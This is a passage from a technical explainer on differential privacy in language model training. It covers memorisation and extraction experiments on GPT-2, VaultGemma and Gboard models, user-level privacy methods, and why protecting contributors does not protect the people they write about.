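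They trained two versions of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, for 15 epochs. One had already learned English from ordinary training, and the other started from random parameters. They then gave each model the beginning of every statement and measured the probability it assigned to the correct final word. A group of facts counted as learned if this probability averaged at least 0.5.

Without noise, the pretrained model learned even facts that appeared once per epoch. With a noise multiplier of 0.1, which gives practically no formal privacy (ε = 1,311), it needed more repetitions. The paper gives the number needed as 30 per epoch in one sentence and 7 in another. The correct value is probably 7, since the paper contrasts it with 30 for the randomly initialised model and calls the difference stark. At ε = 30, the pretrained model needed 60 repetitions. At ε = 13 and ε = 6, it learned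 none of the facts.

This was a severe failure to learn. The group sizes imply a dataset of only 580 sentences per epoch, so a fact repeated 60 times made up about a tenth of the data and appeared roughly 900 times during training. Group privacy gives no useful protection to 60 records with ε = 13 each, and an attacker who could watch every training step might well have detected them, but the finished model did not give the answer.

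Small batches explain much of this. Each batch had about 64 sentences, so its clipped gradients could add up to at most 64C. Even the smallest GPT-2 has more than 80 million trainable parameters, so at ε = 13 the total noise was about a hundred times longer than this maximum. In VaultGemma's training, the noise was at most 1/27 of the longest possible sum. Gradients partly cancel, so the real sums were shorter in both cases. The noise-batch ratio was about 9,000 times higher in the GPT-2 experiment.

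The thresholds therefore do not apply to training on web-scale data, either as counts or as shares of the dataset. If a fact had to make up a tenth of the data, a private model could learn almost nothing about the world. The experiment also used fixed sentence templates, whereas web text surrounds a fact with related information that may make it easier to learn. Requiring an average probability of 0.5 is also strict. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.2 would fail, although someone who asked it ten times would probably see that answer at least once.

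Even similar training runs with the same ε can have different thresholds. In *Empirical Privacy Variance*, Hu, Wu and colleagues trained language models with the same ε and δ but different settings, such as batch size or learning rate, and found large differences in how much the models memorised. The exact GPT-2 thresholds depend on the set-up, so they are best read as evidence that more noise requires more repetition.

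### Email addresses repeated fifty times

A second experiment gives some reason to think that private training can protect repeated information well beyond its formal guarantee. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) inserted 800 email addresses and phone numbers into a dataset of 75,000 other examples, repeating each between 1 and 50 times. They then trained four existing models further on this data (*fine-tuning*) for three epochs. The attack gave each model the text before an address or number and checked whether the model produced that address or number.

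Without privacy measures, repetition greatly increased the share of items that models reproduced. Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters, reproduced 47% of the items that had appeared five times and 88% of those repeated ten times. Meta's Llama 3.2 1B reached 95% at 20 repetitions. VaultGemma was more resistant but still reproduced 46% of the items repeated 50 times. Its private pretraining does not formally protect data added later through ordinary training.

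Noor and colleagues also tested clipping without noise. For Llama, clipping lowered the memorisation rate at twenty repetitions from 95% to 39%, but at fifty repetitions the model still produced every item. For Gemma 3 1B, clipping raised the rate at fifty repetitions from 62% to 83%. Clipping limits each record's gradient but does little to stop fifty equal gradients from adding up.

With clipping and noise at ε = 5, none of the four models produced any address or number. Ten attempts per item with random sampling also recovered nothing, and so did tests at ε = 3 and ε = 8 on items repeated 1, 10 and 50 times. A guarantee of ε = 5 for one record gives essentially no guarantee for 50 records together, so the noise protected these items much better than was formally guaranteed.

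Some of that protection came from the models learning less overall. On a task with three possible answers, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, VaultGemma's accuracy fell from 54% with ordinary fine-tuning to 32% with private fine-tuning, which is no better than guessing. Llama's fell from 79% to 47%. All versions used the same small learning rate, and the optimiser takes smaller steps when gradients are noisy, so the private models may have changed too little to memorise anything. But Gemma 2 2B still scored 74%, down from 87%, and revealed nothing either, so for that model the noise protected an address repeated fifty times with a moderate loss of accuracy.

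This result is reassuring for someone whose phone number appears fifty times in a company's customer records, but less so for a public figure. Fifty copies made up only 0.06% of the fine-tuning examples, and each batch had 64 examples, so most batches contained no copy of any given item. The attack was also fairly simple. The result may not carry over to a mayor with thousands of records in a web-scale dataset, where training uses batches of half a million.

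### What VaultGemma learned

VaultGemma is the best available test at that scale. Its architecture is mostly the same as that of Google's Gemma 2 models, and Google trained it on the Gemma 2 27B dataset, which contains web pages, code and scientific articles, mostly in English. Google filtered out "certain personal information" beforehand, so the noise was not the only privacy measure. According to the *VaultGemma* report, the privacy unit is only 1,024 tokens long because shorter sequences save computation, which Google used for the large batches that private training needs.

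The noise greatly reduced VaultGemma's factual knowledge. The model correctly answered 11.24% of the questions in TriviaQA, a general-knowledge benchmark, compared with 39.75% for Gemma 3 1B, a model of the same size trained without the noise. GPT-2's largest version got 6%. On SocialIQA, which asks about everyday social situations, the scores were closer, at 46.16% for VaultGemma and 49.28% for Gemma 3 1B. Guessing would give about 33%.

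These results fit the account of gradients and noise. Evidence about how people behave appears in nearly every story, and so in an enormous number of records, while the answer to a trivia question may appear in a few hundred or a few dozen. But Gemma 3 also had newer training data and methods, so DP does not explain the whole gap. Facts that people write quiz questions about tend to appear on many pages, so VaultGemma's correct answers are consistent with Google's statement that the model can generally provide information found in many sequences.

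Google also tested whether VaultGemma had memorised text from its training data. Its researchers gave the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They counted a continuation as approximately memorised if it differed from the original by no more than 10%. They found no exact or approximate matches for VaultGemma, whereas every earlier Gemma model they tested had memorised a detectable amount.

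### Testing passages that occur often

In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi argued that a test on uniformly drawn samples mostly covers text that appears once, which models rarely memorise. They therefore chose 100-token passages that were more likely to be memorised. Each passage appeared at least five times in the Pile, and its first half was always followed there by the same second half. They excluded passages whose second half was repetitive or already contained in the first half, which left 14,460 passages.

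VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly on the first attempt, about 1,100 passages. Another 5% or so matched to within a tenth of the text. The other models did somewhat worse from a privacy standpoint:

| Model | Private training | Exact match | Within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | yes | 7.6% | 12.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | no | 10.7% | 18.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | no | 10.9% | 17.1% |
| Gemma 7B | no | 13.6% | 21.2% |

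With five attempts per passage, exact matches rose to 9.8% for VaultGemma and 13.6% for Gemma 2 2B. When Diwan and colleagues required 75 matching tokens instead of 50, the figures were 4.3% and about 7.8%.

The two tests are compatible because they sampled very different passages. If Google's million samples were a simple random draw, finding no matches would still leave room for a true rate of about three in a million, or some 38,000 sequences in the whole dataset. The 1,100 passages that VaultGemma completed would fill only 5,500 sequences if each had five copies. A random sample of a million would contain 0.4 of those sequences on average, so Google's test would most likely have missed them all. (The passages may have many more copies than that, and other memorised passages surely exist outside the benchmark.)

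Neither result conflicts with the formal guarantee, which covers only one copy of a passage at a time.

The effect of repetition is less clear from the test, because the number of copies is known only for the Pile. Diwan and colleagues could not count how often each passage appears in Gemma's unreleased dataset. A string with five copies in the much smaller Pile could easily have hundreds among Gemma's 13 trillion tokens, well above the break-even point of 48, or it could have none. Without the counts, nobody outside Google can plot VaultGemma's memorisation against k to find out how many copies of a passage it takes for the model to memorise it.

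A language model can also complete a passage it never trained on if the continuation is predictable enough, as it often is in legal notices and standard computer code. Predictability can't explain every match, since one of the published examples is the second half of a cryptographic hash, a string of seemingly random characters that no model could guess. The share of the 1,100 matches that are equally hard to guess is unknown.

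Model size also confounds the comparison with Gemma 2 2B. VaultGemma's memorisation rate is 30% lower, but Gemma 2 2B is twice as large, and larger models memorise more. Llama 3.2 1B is the right size but was trained on different data. The 30% is therefore only a rough estimate of how much DP reduced memorisation of common passages. The reduction still seems modest next to the drop of more than two thirds in TriviaQA performance relative to Gemma 3 1B, perhaps because the passages appear more often in the training data than a typical trivia answer.

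Most of these passages probably have little to do with anyone's private life, so Diwan and colleagues also tried to obtain personal data. They gave VaultGemma 200 prompts such as "Email address of Sarah is" and searched the web for the details in its replies. In two cases they confirmed that the information matched a real person. One was an employee of a London council. The model gave the person's full name, the correct employer and an email address that exists.

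This is weak evidence of memorisation, as the researchers acknowledge. They could not check whether the details were in the training data, and a model that combines a common name with a well-known organisation will sometimes match a real employee by chance. The sample is also smaller than it seems, because six prompt templates and ten first names allow only 60 different prompts, and the model was set to give the same reply every time to the same prompt. The two matches in 200 are therefore not a reliable estimate of how often such prompts reveal real people.

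### False statements about what the model half knows

Ramesh and colleagues found that when private models have not learned a fact, they tend to write something false rather than leave it out. In their main experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model whose training data ends in 2020, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. These included 124 articles about recent AI products, companies and people, and 231 on science, all of them newer than GPT-J's original data. They chose AI articles that overlapped so that a private model would have a chance to learn facts from several records.

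The model then wrote each article from its title. A second language model split the text into individual claims and checked each one against the real article. For the AI topics, the article supported 37.7% of claims after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. The original GPT-J, which had seen none of these articles, scored 32.9%. For the science topics, the share fell from 56.1% to 53.5% at ε = 8.

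The automatic checker agreed only moderately with human judgement, so five graduate students rated claims from 30 of the AI topics. Where both models had written relatively accurate texts, the students gave the ordinary model an average truth score of 0.51 and the private model 0.43 at ε = 16. In the less accurate texts, the truth scores hardly differed.

Fine-tuning with DP made unsupported claims a larger share of the text, mainly by removing supported ones. At ε = 8, the number of distinct unsupported claims about AI topics barely changed, from 1,992 to 2,011, while supported claims fell from 1,198 to 1,019. For science, both numbers fell, but supported claims fell more. The private texts were nearly as long as the others, so a reader could not tell from their length that facts were missing.

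Some falsehoods became more frequent. The researchers had each model write several versions of every article and looked for unsupported claims that appeared in at least two of them. At ε = 8, the number of such claims rose from 560 to 633 for science and from 494 to 509 for AI. The private models repeatedly described AlphaEvolve, a Google coding system, as a video game and invented details such as its developer and types of enemies. The ordinary model also got AlphaEvolve wrong but came closer, describing it as scientific software.

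VaultGemma showed larger losses, as expected when noise affects everything a model learns and not just a final round of training. In its texts about the AI topics, 43.2% of claims were supported, compared with 49.4% for Gemma 2 2B, which used the same mix of training data. On science, the figures were 39.5% and 50.3%. The largest version of GPT-2 scored 39.1% on science, about the same as VaultGemma, even though Wikipedia's editors wrote those articles after GPT-2's release. Gemma 2 2B's larger size may explain part of its lead over VaultGemma, but the smaller Gemma 3 1B also scored about 50% on both sets of topics.

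Ramesh and colleagues used a simple model to show how noise can cause false statements. The model only counts which word follows which, and they trained it on invented statements linking a person, a food and a place. Of 25,000 possible statements, 2,000 were true. They added Laplace noise to the counts and set negative results to zero. This gave positive counts to many pairs of words that had never occurred together, so the model sometimes combined them, and its share of false statements rose with the amount of noise.

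Something similar seems to happen in large models. The private versions of GPT-J spread their probability over more candidate words at each point in a text. This also happened on topics GPT-J had learned before fine-tuning, but the order of the most likely words changed less on those topics, and accuracy stayed about the same. On topics the model had learned poorly, more of the probability went to wrong words.

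The researchers did not report separate scores for articles about people, but we can imagine the consequences for someone like the mayor. Thousands of records would teach a private model the mayor's name and office. A few dozen might teach it only a vague association between the mayor and a hospital, and when asked for details it could give the wrong illness. One of the private GPT-J models made a similar error when writing about a medical treatment. It repeatedly named a doctor as the founder and former president of a professional society, which the source article did not support.

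## Training that protects everything one contributor wrote

Repeated information survives DP-SGD because the method clips each record separately. If training clips all of one person's records together, five thousand records can influence the model no more than one could. Researchers have mostly grouped records by contributor, because phones and email accounts already keep each person's writing separate.

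### Clipping a whole phone's text at once

The method comes from work on phone keyboards, which suggest the next word as people type. Every typed word is a training example, so one person can supply many thousands of examples and may type the same password or diagnosis several times. In *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models*, McMahan, Ramage and colleagues (2017) therefore made each user's whole typing history the privacy unit. They ruled out applying group privacy to example-level DP because the resulting ε would have been prohibitively large.

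Their algorithm, DP-FedAvg, builds on *federated learning*, in which phones train the model themselves and send back changes to it instead of the text. One round goes like this:

1. The server selects each user independently with a small probability.
2. Each selected phone downloads the current model and trains it for several steps on its own text.
3. The phone subtracts the old parameters from the new ones. If this difference, called the update, is longer than a threshold C, the phone scales it down to length C.
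4. The server averages the updates, adds Gaussian noise in proportion to C, and applies the result to the shared model.

Suppose someone has typed a diagnosis fifty times. The fifty gradients still point in roughly the same direction, but the phone adds them together before clipping limits its whole update to length C. The server adds enough noise to hide an update of that length, regardless of how many messages contributed to it.

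McMahan and colleagues tested the algorithm on a public dataset with 763,430 users. Their model, a recurrent network of an older type than today's language models, predicted the next word correctly 17.5% of the time at ε = 4.6 and δ = 10⁻⁹, about as often as without privacy. Private training needed roughly 60 times as much computation, mainly because each round used 5,000 users on average instead of 100. With more noise, at ε of about 2, accuracy fell to 16.3%. The procedure that gave ε = 4.6 would give ε = 1.2 with 100 million users, because each user would take part much less often. *DP-LAC* (2026), which proposes a new way to adjust the clipping, still calls DP-FedAvg the de facto algorithm for private federated learning.

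### Recognising contributors from new writing

A company that fine-tunes a language model on its customers' emails usually does so in a data centre, where it can pool the emails regardless of who wrote them. In *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models*, Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues (2023) tested whether an outsider could find out who had contributed. Their attacker has a few texts by a person, but none of the training texts. The attacker compares the probabilities that the original and fine-tuned models assign to these texts. A large increase after fine-tuning suggests that the person's writing was in the training data. The fact that someone contributed can itself reveal something sensitive, for example if every contributor has a rare disease.

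Kandpal and colleagues measured how often the attack ranked a real contributor above a non-contributor, so guessing would score 50%. Against a model with 125 million parameters, the attack scored 88% for senders in the Enron emails, 66% for news websites and 56% for Reddit commenters. With only a single email, it scored 73% on the Enron data. They compared model sizes only on the news data, where a model ten times larger was no more vulnerable.

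The most exposed contributors are those who write a lot and those whose writing stands out. Kandpal and colleagues prove that, for an idealised model that has perfectly learned the mix of all contributors' writing, the attacker's average score for one contributor is at most α · χ², where α is that contributor's share of the data and χ² measures how much their writing differs from everyone else's. Enron senders were exposed in both ways, because this version of the data had only 136 of them, which made their average share large, and their emails contain names and signatures that distinguish them.

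Even a short habitual phrase helps the attacker. When the researchers added the same ten tokens to every comment by a simulated Reddit user, the attack's score rose from 56% to 65%. Using less of each contributor's writing lowered the score. For simulated news sites with a shared phrase, it fell from 77% with 100 articles per site to almost 50% with five.

Example-level DP reduced the score on the Enron emails from 88% to between 65% and 68%, at ε from 2 to 32. Much of this reduction may come from poorer learning, because even at ε = 32 the private model ended up worse than an ordinary model was after a third of a pass through the data. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the attack detected six or seven of the 68 senders with DP (about 9–10%) and three without it (4.4%), but this difference could easily be chance.

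User-level DP limits such attacks directly. At ε = 1 and a negligible δ, a test with a 1% false-alarm rate can detect a contributor at most 2.7% of the time, no matter how many emails the person sent or how distinctive they are.

### Two methods for data centres

The idea behind DP-FedAvg also works in data centres, without phones. Two 2024 papers, by Charles et al. and Chua et al., independently compared two ways to fine-tune language models with user-level DP. Both methods use a *contribution bound*, k, which limits how many of a person's records the training uses.

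*Example-level sampling* leaves DP-SGD almost unchanged:

1. Keep at most k records from each contributor and discard the rest.
2. Calculate how much noise a group of k records needs for the desired ε and δ, using the tight group accounting described earlier.
3. Run DP-SGD with that noise, drawing and clipping individual records as usual.

*User-level sampling* changes the training step itself:

1. Draw a batch of contributors, each with the same probability.
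2. For each of them, draw up to k records at random and average the gradients.
3. Clip each person's average to length C.
4. Sum the clipped averages, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC, divide by the expected number of contributors, and update the model.

The privacy calculation for user-level sampling is the same as for ordinary DP-SGD, with contributors in place of records. The method also doesn't have to discard anything permanently. With the six newspaper articles from earlier and k = 2, example-level sampling would drop one of Lena's three articles before training begins. User-level sampling would use two of the three each time it draws Lena, and the pair could change from step to step.

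Which method needs less noise depends on how similar each person's records are. Suppose every contributor has 16 records whose gradients have length 1. If each person's gradients are at right angles to one another, that person's average gradient has length ¼. The trainer can then set C to ¼ without clipping anything, and the noise shrinks with it. If each person's gradients point in the same direction, the average has length 1, so the trainer can't reduce the noise this way.

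The analysis by Charles and colleagues implies that, for the same number of gradient calculations per step, user-level sampling adds less noise in the first case if example-level sampling needs a noise multiplier more than 4 times as large. In the second case, the multiplier would have to be more than 16 times as large, which the researchers conjecture never happens. Example-level sampling has an advantage in the second case because it spreads a person's records over many batches. User-level sampling puts all 16 records in the same batch, and an occasional large influence weakens privacy more than frequent small ones.

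User-level sampling therefore suits people who write about many different things. Most contributors are probably closer to that than to someone who writes the same message sixteen times. In a simulation with artificial data, the advantage of user-level sampling grew as each person's data became more varied.

### Choosing the contribution bound

With example-level sampling, a trainer who keeps all the data has to add enough noise to protect the heaviest contributor. In Chua and colleagues' version of the Enron emails, the heaviest sender had 5,049 records, while the average was 13.2 and the median was 2. Protecting all of that sender's records would require an enormous amount of noise. Capping each sender at 2 records would require far less but would discard at least 85% of the 240,173 records.

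In *Bounding User Contributions for User-Level Differentially Private Mean Estimation*, Rameshwar and Tandon (2025) solve an easier version of this problem exactly. They publish the average of many people's numbers with Laplace noise and limit how much each person can change the total. Lowering this limit by one unit reduces the noise in the total by 1/ε, but it can distort the total by half a unit for every person whose data exceeds the limit. The two effects balance when about 2/ε people reach or exceed the limit, which is two people at ε = 1 and twenty at ε = 0.1. Stronger privacy therefore calls for a tighter limit, even though more people then lose some of their influence. For a list of d numbers, the number of people rises to 2d/ε.

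Fine-tuning a language model has no such exact solution, and trying many bounds would take a lot of computation. Charles and colleagues found that the median number of records per contributor works well as the bound for example-level sampling. The best bounds were about 128 for questions and answers from Stack Overflow, a programming site, and about 16 for news articles. Both were almost exactly the median, and similar bounds worked across different values of ε and amounts of computation. A trainer can calculate the median with DP, so the choice of bound need not reveal anything about individual contributors.

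For user-level sampling, each step calculates gradients for up to M × k records, where M is the expected number of contributors in a batch. Charles and colleagues choose M and k by predicting the noise:

1. Start with small values of M and k.
2. Using the pretrained model, estimate how much doubling k would shorten a typical contributor's average gradient. This would allow a smaller C.
3. Calculate how much doubling M would reduce the required noise multiplier.
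4. Double whichever reduces the predicted noise more, and repeat until M × k reaches the number of gradients that the trainer can afford.

On Stack Overflow at ε = 4, this favoured many contributors with few records each, and it was better to increase M to 512 before using more than one record per person. Earlier federated experiments had used 256 records from each of 1,000 users, partly because communication with phones is slow. In a data centre, 64 records from each of 4,096 users gave better results for about the same computation. The estimate in the second step uses private data, so a strict guarantee would have to account for it too.

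An alternative is to keep every record but give heavy contributors' records less influence. In *User-Level Differential Privacy in Medical Machine Learning*, Kaiser, Eigenmann and colleagues divide each person's privacy budget among their records. One version selects heavy contributors' records less often, and another clips them more tightly. They tested both on 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients, with 1 to 92 images each. At ε = 8 per patient, the classifiers were about as accurate as those trained with example-level DP, and the choice of bound hardly mattered.

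This approach treats the number of records per person as public, which could be sensitive for hospital patients. It also becomes less useful when the numbers vary as widely as in the Enron data. Under the simplest division, the sender with 5,049 records would have an ε of about 0.0016 for each one, so the model could learn almost nothing from any single record. Kaiser and colleagues suggest a cut-off for such cases.

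### What the protection costs

Chua and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest version of GPT-2, with 125 million parameters, on the Enron emails. They measured *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 20 is equivalent to guessing among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. With example-level sampling and randomly selected records, the results were:

| Privacy per sender | k = 2 | k = 5 | k = 10 |
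|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 1 | 35.7 | 34.3 | 35.2 |
| ε = 3 | 32.0 | 30.9 | 31.5 |
| ε = 8 | 30.1 | 28.7 | 28.5 |
| No noise | 23.0 | 19.9 | 19.5 |

Without noise, more records per sender always helped. At ε = 1 and ε = 3, using ten records per sender instead of five required extra noise that outweighed the benefit of the extra data. Even at ε = 8, the best private result was far worse than that of the model trained without noise.

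User-level sampling did slightly better once the researchers tuned both methods, with a perplexity of 33.4 against 33.5 at ε = 1, and 28.3 against 28.5 at ε = 8. The difference is too small to matter much in practice, and the set-up may have disadvantaged example-level sampling. When a sender had fewer than k emails, the software repeated some of them to reach k. The count of 5,049 also overstates how much that sender wrote, because an email to ten people became ten records. A random selection could therefore include the same message several times.

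They also tested a more sophisticated algorithm that theorists had proved optimal under certain assumptions. It adds less noise when different people's gradients are close together, but it would have helped here only if most of them were within about a tenth of the clipping length of one another. In both datasets they examined, the gradients were typically about a full clipping length apart.

Charles and colleagues worked at a much larger scale, with a model of 350 million parameters and 136 million Stack Overflow examples from 342,477 users. Their second dataset, CC-News, had about 708,000 articles from 8,759 websites, and each website counted as one "user". They first pretrained the model on web text without DP, after removing pages that overlapped with either dataset.

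On Stack Overflow, user-level sampling matched or beat example-level sampling in every test. Its lead was largest at small ε or with more computation. On CC-News, it did better in many settings but not all. According to the original paper, it did especially well there at small ε, but the later summary by Ganesh and Charles says it did worse when they "wanted more privacy" or used little computation. Both accounts report that user-level sampling benefits more from extra computation. Having more contributors helps example-level sampling more.

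Both methods improved on the pretrained model in every setting, so fine-tuning was worthwhile despite the noise. This result is more encouraging than the Enron email perplexities, though it comes from larger datasets and a different model.

The ε values reported in both studies are useful for comparing the methods but not as guarantees. Both teams calculated privacy as if each batch were drawn independently at random, but their software used shuffled data, which can give weaker protection. For most of the CC-News results, Charles and colleagues also assumed ten times as many websites as the dataset contained. With the real number, the same ε would have required more noise.

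### Phone keyboards in use

Google has used user-level DP in Gboard, its phone keyboard, for several years. The first versions used DP-FedAvg, whose privacy calculation relies on selecting users at random. Phones aren't available for every training round, so the server can't fully control who takes part. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023) describes a switch to DP-FTRL, an algorithm that doesn't need random selection. It adds noise that is correlated between rounds, so some of the noise from one round cancels out in later ones.

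In 2022, a Spanish-language model for Spain became the first Google production model trained on user data to have a published formal DP guarantee, with ε = 8.9. In *Advances in private training for production on-device language models*, Xu and Zhang (2024) reported that more than 30 Gboard models had such guarantees, with ε between 0.994 and 13.69 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰. They knew of no larger deployment of user-level DP. In tests with users, the models performed either significantly better than older non-neural models or about as well as language models without DP.

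The ε values, from 0.994 to 13.69, give very different levels of protection. Xu and Zhang describe ε = 1 as strong and ε = 10 as reasonable, but the first Spanish model's guarantee, at ε = 8.9, would by itself allow an observer's odds that someone contributed to rise by a factor of more than 7,000.

Reaching the lowest ε required a very large number of people. For the Brazilian Portuguese model, Google ran 2,000 rounds over 14 days with more than 12,000 phones in each, and no phone could take part more than twice, so at least 12 million different phones must have contributed. The model for Spain, which has fewer users, reached ε = 3.42 after improvements to the algorithm. This method could not give a language with a hundred thousand speakers both a useful keyboard and ε below 1.

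These guarantees apply to each phone, so someone who types on two phones counts as two contributors. They also apply to each model separately, so the privacy losses add up if the same phone helps train several models. The models start from ordinary pretraining on public web text, which the guarantees do not cover.

*Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) reports that by July 2025, every Gboard language model in use that Google had trained on user data had a DP guarantee. Gboard also uses larger models for tasks such as proofreading, but these are difficult to train on phones. Google instead trains a small model privately on what people type and uses its scores to judge which machine-written examples most resemble real typing. It then gives those examples more weight when fine-tuning the larger model, which therefore benefits from private data without training on it directly.

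### Pretraining a large model

No developer appears to have released a large language model pretrained with user-level DP. McMahan and colleagues trained their keyboard model with user-level DP from random parameters, but that model was tiny by current standards. Ganesh and Charles limited their work to fine-tuning because private training needs more computation, which could be impractical for a full pretraining run, and because sensitive data is more common in fine-tuning.

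VaultGemma is still the leading example of private pretraining. The introduction to the *VaultGemma* report says that DP lets a model learn without too much influence from "any single document or user's data", but the model's guarantee covers only single sequences. In the June 2026 talk *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, VaultGemma developer Sinha (2026) presented the model as evidence that DP works at production scale, then turned to fine-tuning on company data.

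One obstacle to going further is that web text often lacks reliable author labels. The survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) lists correlated texts and multiple contributions from one user among the things that complicate privacy accounting for language models. A trainer could group pages by website, as Charles and colleagues did with news. But a large forum with millions of authors would then count as one contributor, and someone who writes for five newspapers would be part of five contributors. A user-level version of VaultGemma would also have to keep different people's texts out of the same sequence.

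The noise would also have to increase. Suppose Google wanted to guarantee VaultGemma's ε and δ to every contributor with up to 100 sequences, using example-level sampling with the same amount of data and number of steps. By the approximation used earlier for VaultGemma, this would take about 6.5 times as much noise, raising the number of parallel sequences needed to match the accumulated noise from about 48 to about 310.

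Larger batches would help much less than they did for VaultGemma. At its original noise level, doubling the batch size requires only about a third more noise to keep the same level of privacy, so the model still improves. At the higher level, doubling the batch size requires almost twice as much noise, which cancels nearly all of the benefit. Collecting more data from more contributors, or limiting each contributor to fewer than 100 sequences, would work better. The model would learn less about rarely mentioned facts, but it could still learn what several hundred contributors had each written once.

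## Why protecting contributors does not protect the people they write about

Suppose a thousand people each write one article about the mayor's heart surgery, and a company trains a model on all the articles with user-level DP at ε = 1. Each writer gets strong protection, but the mayor gets almost none, because removing every mention of the surgery would mean changing the data of a thousand contributors. If ε grows linearly with the number of contributors whose data changes, the mayor's guarantee is ε = 1,000.

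Each author wrote only one article, so removing an author removes one record. User-level DP therefore gives the mayor the same protection as example-level DP.

User-level DP does help a subject when few people write about them. If one hostile blogger wrote all thousand articles, the articles would count as a single unit, and the blogger's guarantee would cover the mayor too. With two bloggers, the mayor's guarantee would be ε = 2. A subject's protection depends on how many different people write about them, which is a small number for someone mentioned only in a sister's messages and a very large one for most people in public life.

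### Secrets that several contributors share

In *Understanding Unintended Memorization in Language Models Under Federated Learning* (2020), Thakkar, Ramaswamy and colleagues at Google tested this with *canaries*, random phrases that a model could know only by memorising them. They planted 90 five-word canaries in training text from 392,000 Stack Overflow users. Between about 8 and 100 users shared each canary, which replaced 1%, 10% or all of their sentences. A canary counted as memorised if the model, given its first two words, rated the true ending as more likely than any of two million random endings.

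A model trained with federated learning and no noise memorised 26 of the 90 phrases. With user-level DP at ε = 18.8, the number fell to 12, while next-word accuracy fell from 24.5% to 23.3%. A stricter test gave the model only the first word and looked for the phrase among its five most likely continuations. The model trained without noise produced two phrases, and the private model produced none. An ε of 18.8 per user guarantees practically nothing for a hundred users together, so the noise protected these phrases much better than the formal bound requires.

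In another comparison in the same paper, Thakkar and colleagues shuffled all the sentences among artificial users, which spread the copies of each phrase over many more users. The number of copies stayed the same, but the number of memorised phrases rose from 26 to 65, and the number the model could produce rose from 2 to 58. These runs had no noise, and the shuffling also mixed up everyone's ordinary text, so the scattered phrases may not explain the whole increase. Still, the result is less encouraging for the mayor, because facts about a public figure usually reach a model a little at a time from many writers.

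In *Training Production Language Models without Memorizing User Data*, Ramaswamy, Thakkar and colleagues (2020) repeated the test on real phones while training a Spanish model for Gboard. They added 189 simulated phones, each with 200 sentences, some or all of which were copies of a random five-word phrase. The table shows how many of the three phrases for each combination the finished model could complete from their first two words.

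| Phones sharing the phrase | 1 copy per phone | 14 copies per phone | 200 copies per phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 4 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 16 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The number of phones mattered more than the number of copies. The model trained about 230,000 times on each phrase that filled a single phone and could complete none of them. It trained about 257,600 times on each phrase that had 14 copies on each of 16 phones and could complete all three. One copy on each of 16 phones was not enough, probably because one sentence in 200 hardly changes the direction of a phone's update.

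The test was much harsher than normal use. Each simulated phone took part in about 1,150 of the 2,000 rounds, ten to a hundred times as often as a real one. The published settings imply a noise multiplier of 0.8, so one simulated phone's updates could total as much as 1,150C, against accumulated noise of about 36C in any one direction. Even a phrase on a single simulated phone therefore had no meaningful formal protection. The model did not memorize it, probably because each round averaged that phone's update with those of some 20,000 others. Because training took three weeks, it was run only once. With three phrases per combination, some of the differences could be due to chance.

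Ramaswamy and colleagues point out that even a formal guarantee would be weak for the shared phrases. They calculate that if each phone had ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁸, sixteen phones together would have ε = 16 and δ = 0.53. The tighter formula given earlier lowers δ to about 0.05, but ε = 16 alone lets an observer's odds rise by a factor of almost nine million.

They also argue that a keyboard model should often learn what many people type, both for accuracy and to serve smaller groups of speakers well. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023) describes the same aim of capturing patterns that many users share without encoding anything unique to one person. This works well for slang, but a rumour about a teacher that sixteen pupils type to one another is also a shared pattern, and user-level DP treats it the same way as a new slang word.

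### Joining one record to several people

Ganesh and colleagues use the example of an email collection in which Alice writes to Bob that she hopes he is recovering well from surgery. Ordinary user-level DP assigns the email to Alice because she sent it. A dozen other people may also mention Bob's surgery in their emails, and none of those emails count as his. Ganesh and colleagues therefore let one record belong to several people in what they call the *multi-attribution* model.

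The model treats the dataset as a network. Each person is a point, or *node*, and each record is an *edge* that joins everyone it belongs to. An edge in an ordinary network joins two nodes, but here it can join any number, which makes the network a *hypergraph*. The trainer decides whom each edge joins. For emails, Ganesh and colleagues suggest the sender and all recipients. For the six newspaper articles, one could join each author with the people the article is about. Article 4 would then join Tom, the mayor and the council leader. The mayor would have four edges, from articles 1, 2 and 4 as a subject and from article 6 as an author.

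Ganesh and colleagues compare three versions of DP for such a network:

| Definition | Neighbouring datasets differ in | What it hides about the mayor |
|---|---|---|
| Edge-data DP | the text of one record | the text of any one article |
| Fixed-graph DP | the text of all records joined to one person | everything that articles 1, 2, 4 and 6 say |
| Node DP | the presence of one person and all their records | the text, the number of articles and who else is in them |

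Edge-data DP is the same as example-level DP. Fixed-graph DP is much stronger. With a small ε, the model would be nearly the same even if someone replaced every article about the mayor with unrelated text. This protects information about the surgery no matter how many articles report it.

Fixed-graph DP does not hide the pattern of who appears in which record, because neighbouring datasets always have the same pattern. A program that published the names in every article, but none of the text, would satisfy the definition with ε = 0. If forty articles named both the mayor and a heart surgeon, that list would reveal a lot. Ganesh and colleagues say the trainer should keep the pattern secret in practice. Their method uses it only to choose which records to train on, so any leak of the pattern through the model would have to come from that choice.

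Node DP would close this gap, but nobody knows how to achieve it for a large model at a reasonable cost. One difficulty is that removing one person can change which records the trainer keeps for everyone else. Suppose that each person may appear in only one article, and the trainer goes through these four in order:

1. the mayor and the council leader
2. the council leader and the baker
3. the baker and the goalkeeper
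4. the goalkeeper and the bus company's director

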